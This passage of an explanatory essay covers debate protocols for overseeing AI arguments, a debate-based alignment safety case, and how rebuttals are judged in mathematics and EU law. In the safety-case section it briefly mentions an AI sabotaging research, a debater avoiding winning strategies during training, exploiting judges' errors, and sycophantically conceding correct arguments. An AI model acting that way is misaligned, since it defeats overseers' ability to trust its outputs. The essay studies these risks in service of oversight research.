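The completeness result applies when Alice tells the truth, knows the answer to every part, and can split the question in a stable way. She then earns an average of at least 1 ÷ ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. If Bob lies at the start, he must eventually either contradict himself or contradict the person who judges the last claim. Because later rounds are worth more, Alice's gain at that point outweighs her earlier losses.

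### Why delicate arguments fail

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability of

ρ × ε

of being wrong, even if the errors occur in the most damaging combination. When a conclusion needs a certain number of supporting claims, the smallest ρ that works is the number of supporting claims divided by the number that would have to fail to overturn it:

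| Argument | Supporting claims | Failures needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The train can stop, because any one of its three working brakes is enough | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Most studies find that a drug works, because 66 of 99 do | 66 | 17 | About 4 |
| Most studies find that a drug works, because 50 of 99 do | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| A theorem is true, because all 100 steps of its proof are correct | 100 | 1 | 100 |

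Suppose ρ is set at 4 and Alice presents a correct proof with 100 steps. A dishonest Bob can say that the theorem is certainly false but that each step is 99% likely to be correct, the same figures he gave when Alice lied about the prime number. Alice knows that every step is correct, so she says that one of his estimates is too low and gains 0.01 points. If Bob had been honest, she would have earned 1/16, or about 0.06 points, with one round of splitting, so challenging his lie doesn't make up for what she lost.

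Setting ρ at 100 would protect Alice, but her guaranteed reward would fall to 1/10,000. With three rounds of splitting, it would be 1/100,000,000, far too weak a signal for training.

Stability is needed only for accepting true claims. Bob's defence against a false claim works whether or not the argument is stable, so instability makes the protocol less useful but doesn't lead it to reward false answers. The protocol has to reject correct arguments that depend on every one of their many steps, because Bob's estimates can be identical for such an argument and for one that contains a hidden lie.

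Alice can sometimes avoid the problem by arguing differently, since she needs only one stable way to split the question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also hope that disputes will divide neatly into those that need great precision, such as mathematical proofs, and those that rest on a lot of noisy evidence. Debaters could then prove the mathematical parts in Lean and use prover–estimator debate for the rest.

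The main theorem contained an error when the paper first appeared in 2025. The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, meaning how likely one part is to be true given the answers to others. The July 2026 version uses each part's overall probability instead. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined as authors later, found and fixed the error.

### A simpler protocol and a limit on all of them

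The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen then designed a protocol that does not use Bob's probabilities. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which Alice splits her claim into parts and answers each one. Bob then calculates ρ for her argument. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a part at random, favoring the parts that matter more, and they repeat the process until a person can judge the part he has picked.

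Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a statistical method. If most papers actually don't, at least 17 of the 66 must be wrong, so checking one of them at random finds a false claim at least a quarter of the time. If she says only 50 papers support it, one error would change the result. Bob can then object that her argument is too sensitive to a single error, and he wins without reading any of the papers.

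A false claim survives one such debate fairly often, so the debaters repeat the debate. If ρ is 4 and they split claims three times, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing the false claim, and 191 debates raise that chance to at least 95%. Each debate ends with one human judgment, so this takes 191 judgments. If every claim had 99 parts, checking the whole argument would take 970,299.

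This protocol covers the same stable arguments as prover–estimator debate but offers stronger guarantees. It works for each question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the parts of the argument, and doesn't have to know or even guess which parts are false.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on delicate arguments if Bob and the judge can learn the answers only by asking for human judgments. Suppose a claim depends on 100 parts, each of those on 100 more, and each of those on another 100, and a single error anywhere would overturn the claim. To be right 95% of the time, Bob and the judge would need at least 900,000 judgments, almost as many as they would need to check all one million claims. Bob might do better if he had a faster way to find errors.

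Chen and colleagues' single-prover method is similarly restricted, because Li and colleagues show that the robustness it requires is a special case of their condition. If a result can change only when more than 1% of the judgments are wrong, ρ is at most about 100.

### An attempt to train the debaters

None of these theorems shows that language models will learn to play well. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models on a version of prover–estimator debate. The models debated answers to questions about long passages, and stronger models judged. Most of the work used a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the largest model had eight billion.

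The models learned very little. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed. In one published debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave almost all of them a probability near 50%.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way training adjusts a model, but they don't think it refutes the protocol. Their results can't show whether the cause was that mismatch or the models' limited ability. If a prover can't write relevant subclaims, its debates provide little evidence about whether the rules reward good ones. The experiment also used short debates with no deliberately hidden errors, so it did not test obfuscation, the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

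### A safety case with a blank space

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what one might look like for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it by producing false results. Their case has four main claims:

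- The system has learned to play the debate game well.
- A system that plays well gives mostly correct answers.
- Continued training keeps it that way while the company uses it.
- The company can tolerate the mistakes that remain.

The second claim relies on prover–estimator debate, then unpublished, to deal with obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues compare debate to a process that would take an impossible amount of work, in which people judge every branch of every argument. Debate should give the same results as that process apart from small errors, which must not change the conclusions. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to support this stability assumption and left the space for its evidence blank.

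If the assumption fails for some questions, they expect the protocol to return no answer to them, which would be safe. If the assumption fails for most of the questions the company cares about, the protocol won't be much use.

Buhl and colleagues point out other gaps. A model could deliberately avoid some winning strategies during training, so that training never reinforces them. A debater could exploit any mistake that people make repeatedly. Prover–estimator debate also doesn't stop a debater from using a word in two senses, as the argument for the bridge did with "load". Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong case for safety on this basis. Their sketch also requires a proof that the protocol avoids obfuscated arguments, and the first published proof contained an error.

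### How many important arguments are stable?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this question open. Conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence are the most promising. The conclusion of a medical review of dozens of studies may still hold if several of them are bad, and so may a historical claim supported by many independent documents if some of those are unreliable.

Even a stable argument can require too many debates if it has many levels. With ρ at 4 and ten levels, it needs on the order of 4¹⁰ debates, or about a million. A delicate argument causes no difficulty if it is short. If the case for a city's driving charge depends on twenty assumptions, officials can examine all twenty.

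The judge must also be able to assess the evidence. The ten papers on a model's hidden goals, which all relied on one unproven theory, would look like a stable argument. If the theory is false, almost any paper Bob picks will be bad, but a judge who cannot recognise that the theory is false will not reject the paper, and Alice will win every time.

Many safety claims, as usually stated, can be made false by a single flaw. One ruinous clause makes a contract dangerous, and one serious hole makes a program insecure. Such claims become more fragile as the contract or program gets longer.

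A developer can sometimes make a claim more stable by changing what it depends on. In the code change example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would have Alice supply overlapping tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any single one. If the code fails in a way that neither debater can find, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she won't be able to show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable. A company could also change the system itself, for example by making an attacker get through three independent barriers to steal a file. The claim that the file is safe would then still hold if the company were wrong about any one barrier.

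## When a rebuttal has succeeded

In prover–estimator debate, Bob can defeat a false claim without finding its flaw, because the rules state in advance what counts as winning. Most disputes have no such rules, and people judge objections by different tests. They may ask whether the arguer has admitted an error, whether the critic has persuaded the judge, or whether the arguer has failed to meet a burden of proof set beforehand. They may also count an objection only if it came from a procedure that upholds objections to wrong arguments and dismisses objections to right ones. Recent disputes, most of them in mathematics, show that each test can give the wrong answer.

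### Admitting an error

On October 7, 2026, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 mathematics papers it had released the day before. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. A wrong sign can invalidate a proof that needs two quantities to cancel. If each quantity is 3, then 3 − 3 gives the required 0, but 3 + 3 gives 6. Other specialists can confirm such a mistake once someone points out the line that contains it.

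OpenAI published an explanation of the gap in each paper it withdrew, according to the Chinese outlet 金融界 in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other papers, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements. A spokesperson said the company corrects errors where it can and withdraws papers that can't be repaired.

An error defeats an argument only if the conclusion depends on the faulty step and the step cannot be repaired. While formalising the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI. A critic who had found one of them could have made the paper's author admit a mistake, but the theorem would still have been true.

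The person who has to admit an error in an AI argument may not understand the argument. The mathematics blogger Persiflage observes in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that a proof and its author's understanding of it are now quite different things. If someone had told Alpöge that line nine million of the Riemann proof was wrong, Alpöge might have needed to ask Claude whether the error mattered. Asking the model to concede doesn't solve the problem, because a model that has learned to please its users may give up a correct argument when they push back.

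### The abc dispute

An author can also refuse to concede. In 2012 the Japanese mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, about 500 pages long. The conjecture is that when whole numbers *a* and *b* have no common factor and *a* + *b* = *c*, the product of the distinct primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c* is rarely much smaller than *c*. For 5 + 27 = 32, those primes are 5, 3 and 2, and their product is 30.

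Few people could follow the proof. A page from Wellesley College quotes the Fields medallist Gerd Faltings, who tried to read some of the papers and gave up. Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, and Jakob Stix spent a week with Mochizuki in Kyoto in March 2018. They then identified the step they thought failed, Corollary 3.12 in the third of the four papers.

Mochizuki's theory uses many copies of the same mathematical objects and compares measurements made in different copies. Scholze and Stix argued that one can treat the copies as identical without losing anything that matters. If one then makes the measurement scales consistent, the inequality that the proof needs becomes empty. Mochizuki replied that the copies must stay separate, and that by merging them Scholze and Stix had refuted a different theory from his.

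The usual tests give conflicting results on whether Scholze and Stix's rebuttal of Mochizuki's proof succeeded. Many number theorists found the rebuttal convincing, but Mochizuki has never conceded, and a journal published the proof in 2021 after peer review. Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor but took no part in the decision. The Wellesley page describes the result as an impasse, with the proof "neither accepted nor seen as entirely invalid".

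Anyone who defends an opaque argument can reply, as Mochizuki did, that the critic has misunderstood it. Sometimes that is true, and the critic has simplified the argument so much that the objection addresses something the author never said. But a bystander who can't follow the original can't tell whether the simplified version is fair.

In 2025 Mochizuki endorsed translating the theory into Lean, so that the proof could be checked by computer instead of relying on either side's judgement. A complete formal proof of the abc conjecture would settle the matter in his favour, but a failed translation would settle much less. If a critic wrote code that treated the copies as identical and the step failed, Mochizuki could say that the code contained the same misunderstanding.

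### Persuading the judge

An objection may persuade people who can't assess it. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture Alain Connes made in about 1980. It concerns groups, which are collections of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Each group has an associated algebra, and Connes conjectured that the algebra determines the group if the group meets two technical conditions. The model built two different groups with the same algebra, and Lean accepted its 37,000-line proof that both groups meet the conditions.

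A day later J. L. Nielsen argued that one of the groups meets neither condition. The Chinese journalist 梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关”*, announced in the headline that a mathematician had thrown out the result within 24 hours. The article itself is more cautious. It says that ordinary readers can't follow the proofs, and it gives three ways in which Lean's verdict and Nielsen's objection could both be right:

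- The code defines one of the conditions differently from the mathematical literature.
- The code proves the condition for part of the group only.
- The group in the code is not the one OpenAI described.

Nielsen had traced the code for one of the conditions and found that its intermediate results were about a transformed version of the group. Whether they covered every element of the original group depended on how two parts of the construction fitted together, so the evidence did not fully support the headline.

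Nielsen put the objections into Lean too, and that code also compiles. Unless Lean has a fault, two formal proofs can't contradict each other about the same group under the same definitions, so either the two files are about different things or the objections don't contradict OpenAI's theorem. A reader who understands neither file can still see that the way to settle the dispute is to compare the definitions in both with a version that specialists already accept, not to count how many people find Nielsen convincing.

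Even a careful judge with no stake in the result can often be wrong. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who had read a debate chose the false statement more than 40% of the time. Persuading such a judge is therefore only weak evidence that a critic is right.

### Missing a burden of proof

Setting the burden of proof in advance avoids some of this trouble, because the arguer loses if they fail to deliver something specific. Buzzard published four questions about Lean proofs eight days before Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody could say that Buzzard had chosen the tests to pass or fail that proof.

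Zhang and colleagues designed a protocol for questioning a language model that puts the burden of proof on the model. The person decides in advance what evidence the model must provide and how many rounds of questions to allow. If the model doesn't provide that evidence within those rounds, the person rejects the claim, even if the model answered every question fluently.

This test goes wrong when a true claim can't meet the burden in time. In 2013 Harald Helfgott claimed a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes (for example, 11 = 3 + 3 + 5). The first version had problems, and the repaired argument grew to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine reports that a computer confirmed a formal version in November 2026. If a prize committee had given Helfgott ten years to produce a proof that a computer could confirm, it would have rejected a true theorem.

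Rejecting an argument because it did not meet the burden of proof means only that the arguer has not yet shown enough. It would be a mistake to treat the rejection as evidence that the claim is false, especially if few true claims could meet that burden.

Someone also has to decide which side has the burden of proof. If a model recommends a new bridge design, rejecting its argument by default leaves the old bridge in use, which is usually safe. If the model warns that the old bridge is about to collapse, the same rule keeps traffic on a bridge that may be dangerous. The burden of proof should therefore depend on what happens if each side is wrong. The city could close the bridge for a week while engineers inspect it, even if the model's argument hasn't shown that the bridge is unsafe.

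### Objections from a reliable procedure

Admissions, persuasion and missed deadlines are indirect signs that an argument is wrong. An objection from a procedure with low error rates is a better sign, but only if people know those rates.

A few hours after Alpöge released the Riemann proof, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. Vakil wrote in *Hurried Announcement* (2026) that Masullo had used no AI. The number theorist Brian Conrad had been checking the draft for months, and it was "so far looking good". The plan had been to polish it for another year before announcing it.

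According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems found with the help of different AI models. On November 21 the Italian newspaper Il Post, in *C'è un altro matematico che potrebbe aver dimostrato l'ipotesi di Riemann* (2026), said it was too early to tell whether the problems were fatal. It quoted Vakil as saying that mathematicians would accept the proof only once every doubt had been resolved to the community's satisfaction. Two days later the blog Number 10, in *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quoted Conrad describing the draft as "undergoing major revision".

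Several people also sent Persiflage AI analyses of the draft. Persiflage doubted the proof for other reasons but gave the analyses little weight. In Persiflage's experience, ChatGPT often presents easily fixed errors as serious problems.

Suppose an AI reviewer reports a serious error in 95% of drafts that are beyond repair and in 60% of drafts that the author could repair. If half of all drafts are beyond repair, such a report raises the probability that a draft is beyond repair from 50% to only 61%. If the reviewer reported a serious error in just 5% of repairable drafts, the probability would rise to 95%. The difference comes entirely from how often the reviewer reports serious errors in repairable drafts, because it flags the same share of those beyond repair in both cases.

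People could measure these rates by giving AI reviewers papers whose errors are already known to be correctable or fatal. The 47 papers in which Axiom found correctable errors would show how often a reviewer calls a correctable error fatal. OpenAI's withdrawn paper with the sign error would help show whether a reviewer recognises a fatal error, though a proper test would need many more such papers, including some that were not in the reviewer's training data.

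A procedure with an excellent record can still fail on a new kind of case. Lean and a recent version of nanoda had been reliable on ordinary proofs, but anyone relying on either one would have rejected a correct objection to the false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture.

### Replies that nobody can follow

An objection that succeeds at first may fail once the arguer replies, and an AI system may reply with a further argument that the overseer can't follow.

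Suppose an official objects that a model's case for a charge on driving counts some drivers twice. The model replies with 400 pages to show that a correction elsewhere in the calculation cancels the double counting. The official can't follow the reply and asks about one assumption in it. The model sends 300 more pages about that assumption. After each reply, the official must again decide whether to accept reasoning they can't follow, as they had to with the original argument.

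If the last unanswered statement wins, the model will always win, because it can write replies faster than anyone can read them. If an objection instead stands until the official personally understands the answer, the official can defeat any argument by failing to understand it. Under either rule, the outcome does not depend on whether the case for the charge is right.

The official should instead ask how likely the model would be to produce such a reply if the objection were correct. Suppose the official is 80% confident that the objection is correct. Suppose also that the model can produce a reply the official can't fault for 95% of mistaken objections and 90% of correct ones. After the reply, the official should still be about 79% confident. A longer reply of the same kind should change that confidence little.

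This stops the exchange from going on forever, but if the official rejects every argument in this position, about one rejection in five will rest on a mistaken objection. Reducing that share requires evidence that the model could not supply equally well for a wrong argument.

### A limit on rounds

In Zhang and colleagues' protocol, only passed checks count as evidence, so a reply has no weight of its own. The 400 pages would add nothing to the score until the official used them to run a check with a known chance of exposing a false claim.

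Every extra round causes some true claims to be rejected. The table shows how many for Freivalds's test of a matrix product, assuming that in each round the model answers adequately 99% of the time and the person checks correctly 98% of the time.

| Checks the claim must pass | Highest chance that a false claim passes them all | Highest chance of rejecting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 6% |
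| 5 | 3.5% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.12% | 26% |
| 20 | About 1 in 700,000 | 45% |

Increasing the number of checks from five to twenty makes a false claim far less likely to pass, but nearly half of true claims may then fail. These are worst-case figures, and repeating failed checks could recover some of the true claims.

The limit does much more harm if it is too low for the evidence required. The conference organiser who was right 90% of the time needed 332 passed random checks to accept a schedule with 100 requirements. An organiser with time for only 100 such checks would reject every schedule, including correct ones.

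### An independent checker

An overseer can also submit the dispute to a checker that is independent of the model, such as the Lean kernel for a mathematical proof. The model's replies do not affect whether the proof's Lean code compiles.

Requiring a machine check also excludes true claims that nobody has put into a form the checker can handle. Only around 45% of OpenAI's 722 papers came with Lean code, according to Buzzard's post on Xena, and the three withdrawn papers had none. A journal that refused every paper without code would have avoided all three, but it would also have turned away nearly 400 others, most of which OpenAI had not needed to correct by the time it withdrew the three. Some of those papers may contain errors that nobody has found yet, but the rule would still have rejected many correct results.

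The time needed to formalise a proof is falling quickly. On November 9 Anthropic announced that it could now formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, down from 11 days in September. As formalisation gets faster, it becomes more reasonable to demand it and more suspicious if an author can't provide it.

People still have to check what the formal statement means. 梦晨 describes an audit that produced 4,833 findings in five widely used collections of Lean problems. The findings included vacuously true theorems and unsound axioms, all in code that had passed the machine's checks.

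Outside mathematics, the checker is usually a person or another model. If the checker confirms only 80% of true claims, the overseer loses the other 20%. Expert checkers are also slow. Conrad had spent months on Masullo's draft when other readers began to report problems.

### A testable prediction

The official could end the argument about the driving charge by asking for a forecast. Suppose the city can run a six-month trial, and both sides agree beforehand that the charge passes if traffic falls by at least 10%. The official can then decide from the trial's result without reading either reply.

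Chance can make a correct forecast fail. Suppose the charge really causes a fall of 15%, but weather, fuel prices and roadworks make the measured change vary around its true effect with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the variation follows a bell curve, the charge will miss the 10% target about 16% of the time, and a charge with no effect will reach it about 2% of the time. Raising the target to 13% would reduce the chance that an ineffective charge passes to about 0.5%, but would raise the chance that the effective one fails to about 34%.

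The agreement has to be made before the forecast's result is known. Otherwise the model can produce another long argument to explain a failed forecast, perhaps that unusually dry weather brought out more drivers. That explanation may be right, so refusing to hear it is a drawback of agreeing in advance.

A prediction also tests only the conclusion, not the reasoning. Traffic might fall as predicted, but because a large employer moved away. And the rule rejects every claim that has no consequence people can observe before they must decide. It would reject a true argument that a treaty will prevent a war in the 2070s, or a correct warning about a disaster that the city can't safely test.

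### Contesting an automated decision in law

European law already lets people challenge some decisions whose reasoning they can't follow. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

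In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what counts as an automated decision. A lender had turned someone down after the German agency SCHUFA supplied their credit score, and SCHUFA said that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Without that ruling, the lender could have blamed the score and the agency could have blamed the lender, leaving nobody to answer the person's objection.

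Human review also has to be more than symbolic. Uber drivers sued after the company deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud, and in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part in the decisions. An official who just passes the model's 400 pages back to the person who complained has also provided only symbolic review.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but it could be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the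 result. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator must see the protected information and weigh the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 covers decisions based on many types of high-risk AI system, including some used in hiring and credit scoring. Someone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation can help the person object, but Article 86 sets no standard for when an objection succeeds.

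Suppose a bank refuses a loan because its system recorded an applicant's monthly income as €2,400 instead of €4,200. The applicant can challenge that premise with a payslip, without knowing how the system weighs income. Or suppose the system used information that the law forbids lenders to use. The applicant can object to that even if the score was an accurate forecast. The payslip and the law are both independent of the system, so the bank can't defeat either objection by explaining its model at greater length.

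Judges can also shift the burden of proof when a mechanism is opaque. In 1989 the Court of Justice ruled on a pay dispute at the Danish company Danfoss, where employees could not tell how the company had calculated their wages. If women showed that their average pay was lower than men's across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. The women could therefore use statistics to challenge the result without finding the unfair step, and the company's failure to explain its system counted against it.

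This works because courts have records to consult, rules to apply and someone who must give a final answer. They also accept that the process will sometimes go wrong. An honest employer with a confusing pay system could lose, just as a true claim can fail because the rounds run out.

Many AI arguments cannot be checked against anything like the payslip. If a model proposes a new theory of ageing in concepts that biologists lack, they have no existing rule for judging whether the theory is correct, though experiments may eventually test it. There is no agreed standard of fairness for a driving charge either. Courts can review how a government adopted a treaty on a model's advice, including whether it consulted everyone the law required, but they have no record or rule for judging whether the treaty will reduce the risk of war in the 2070s.
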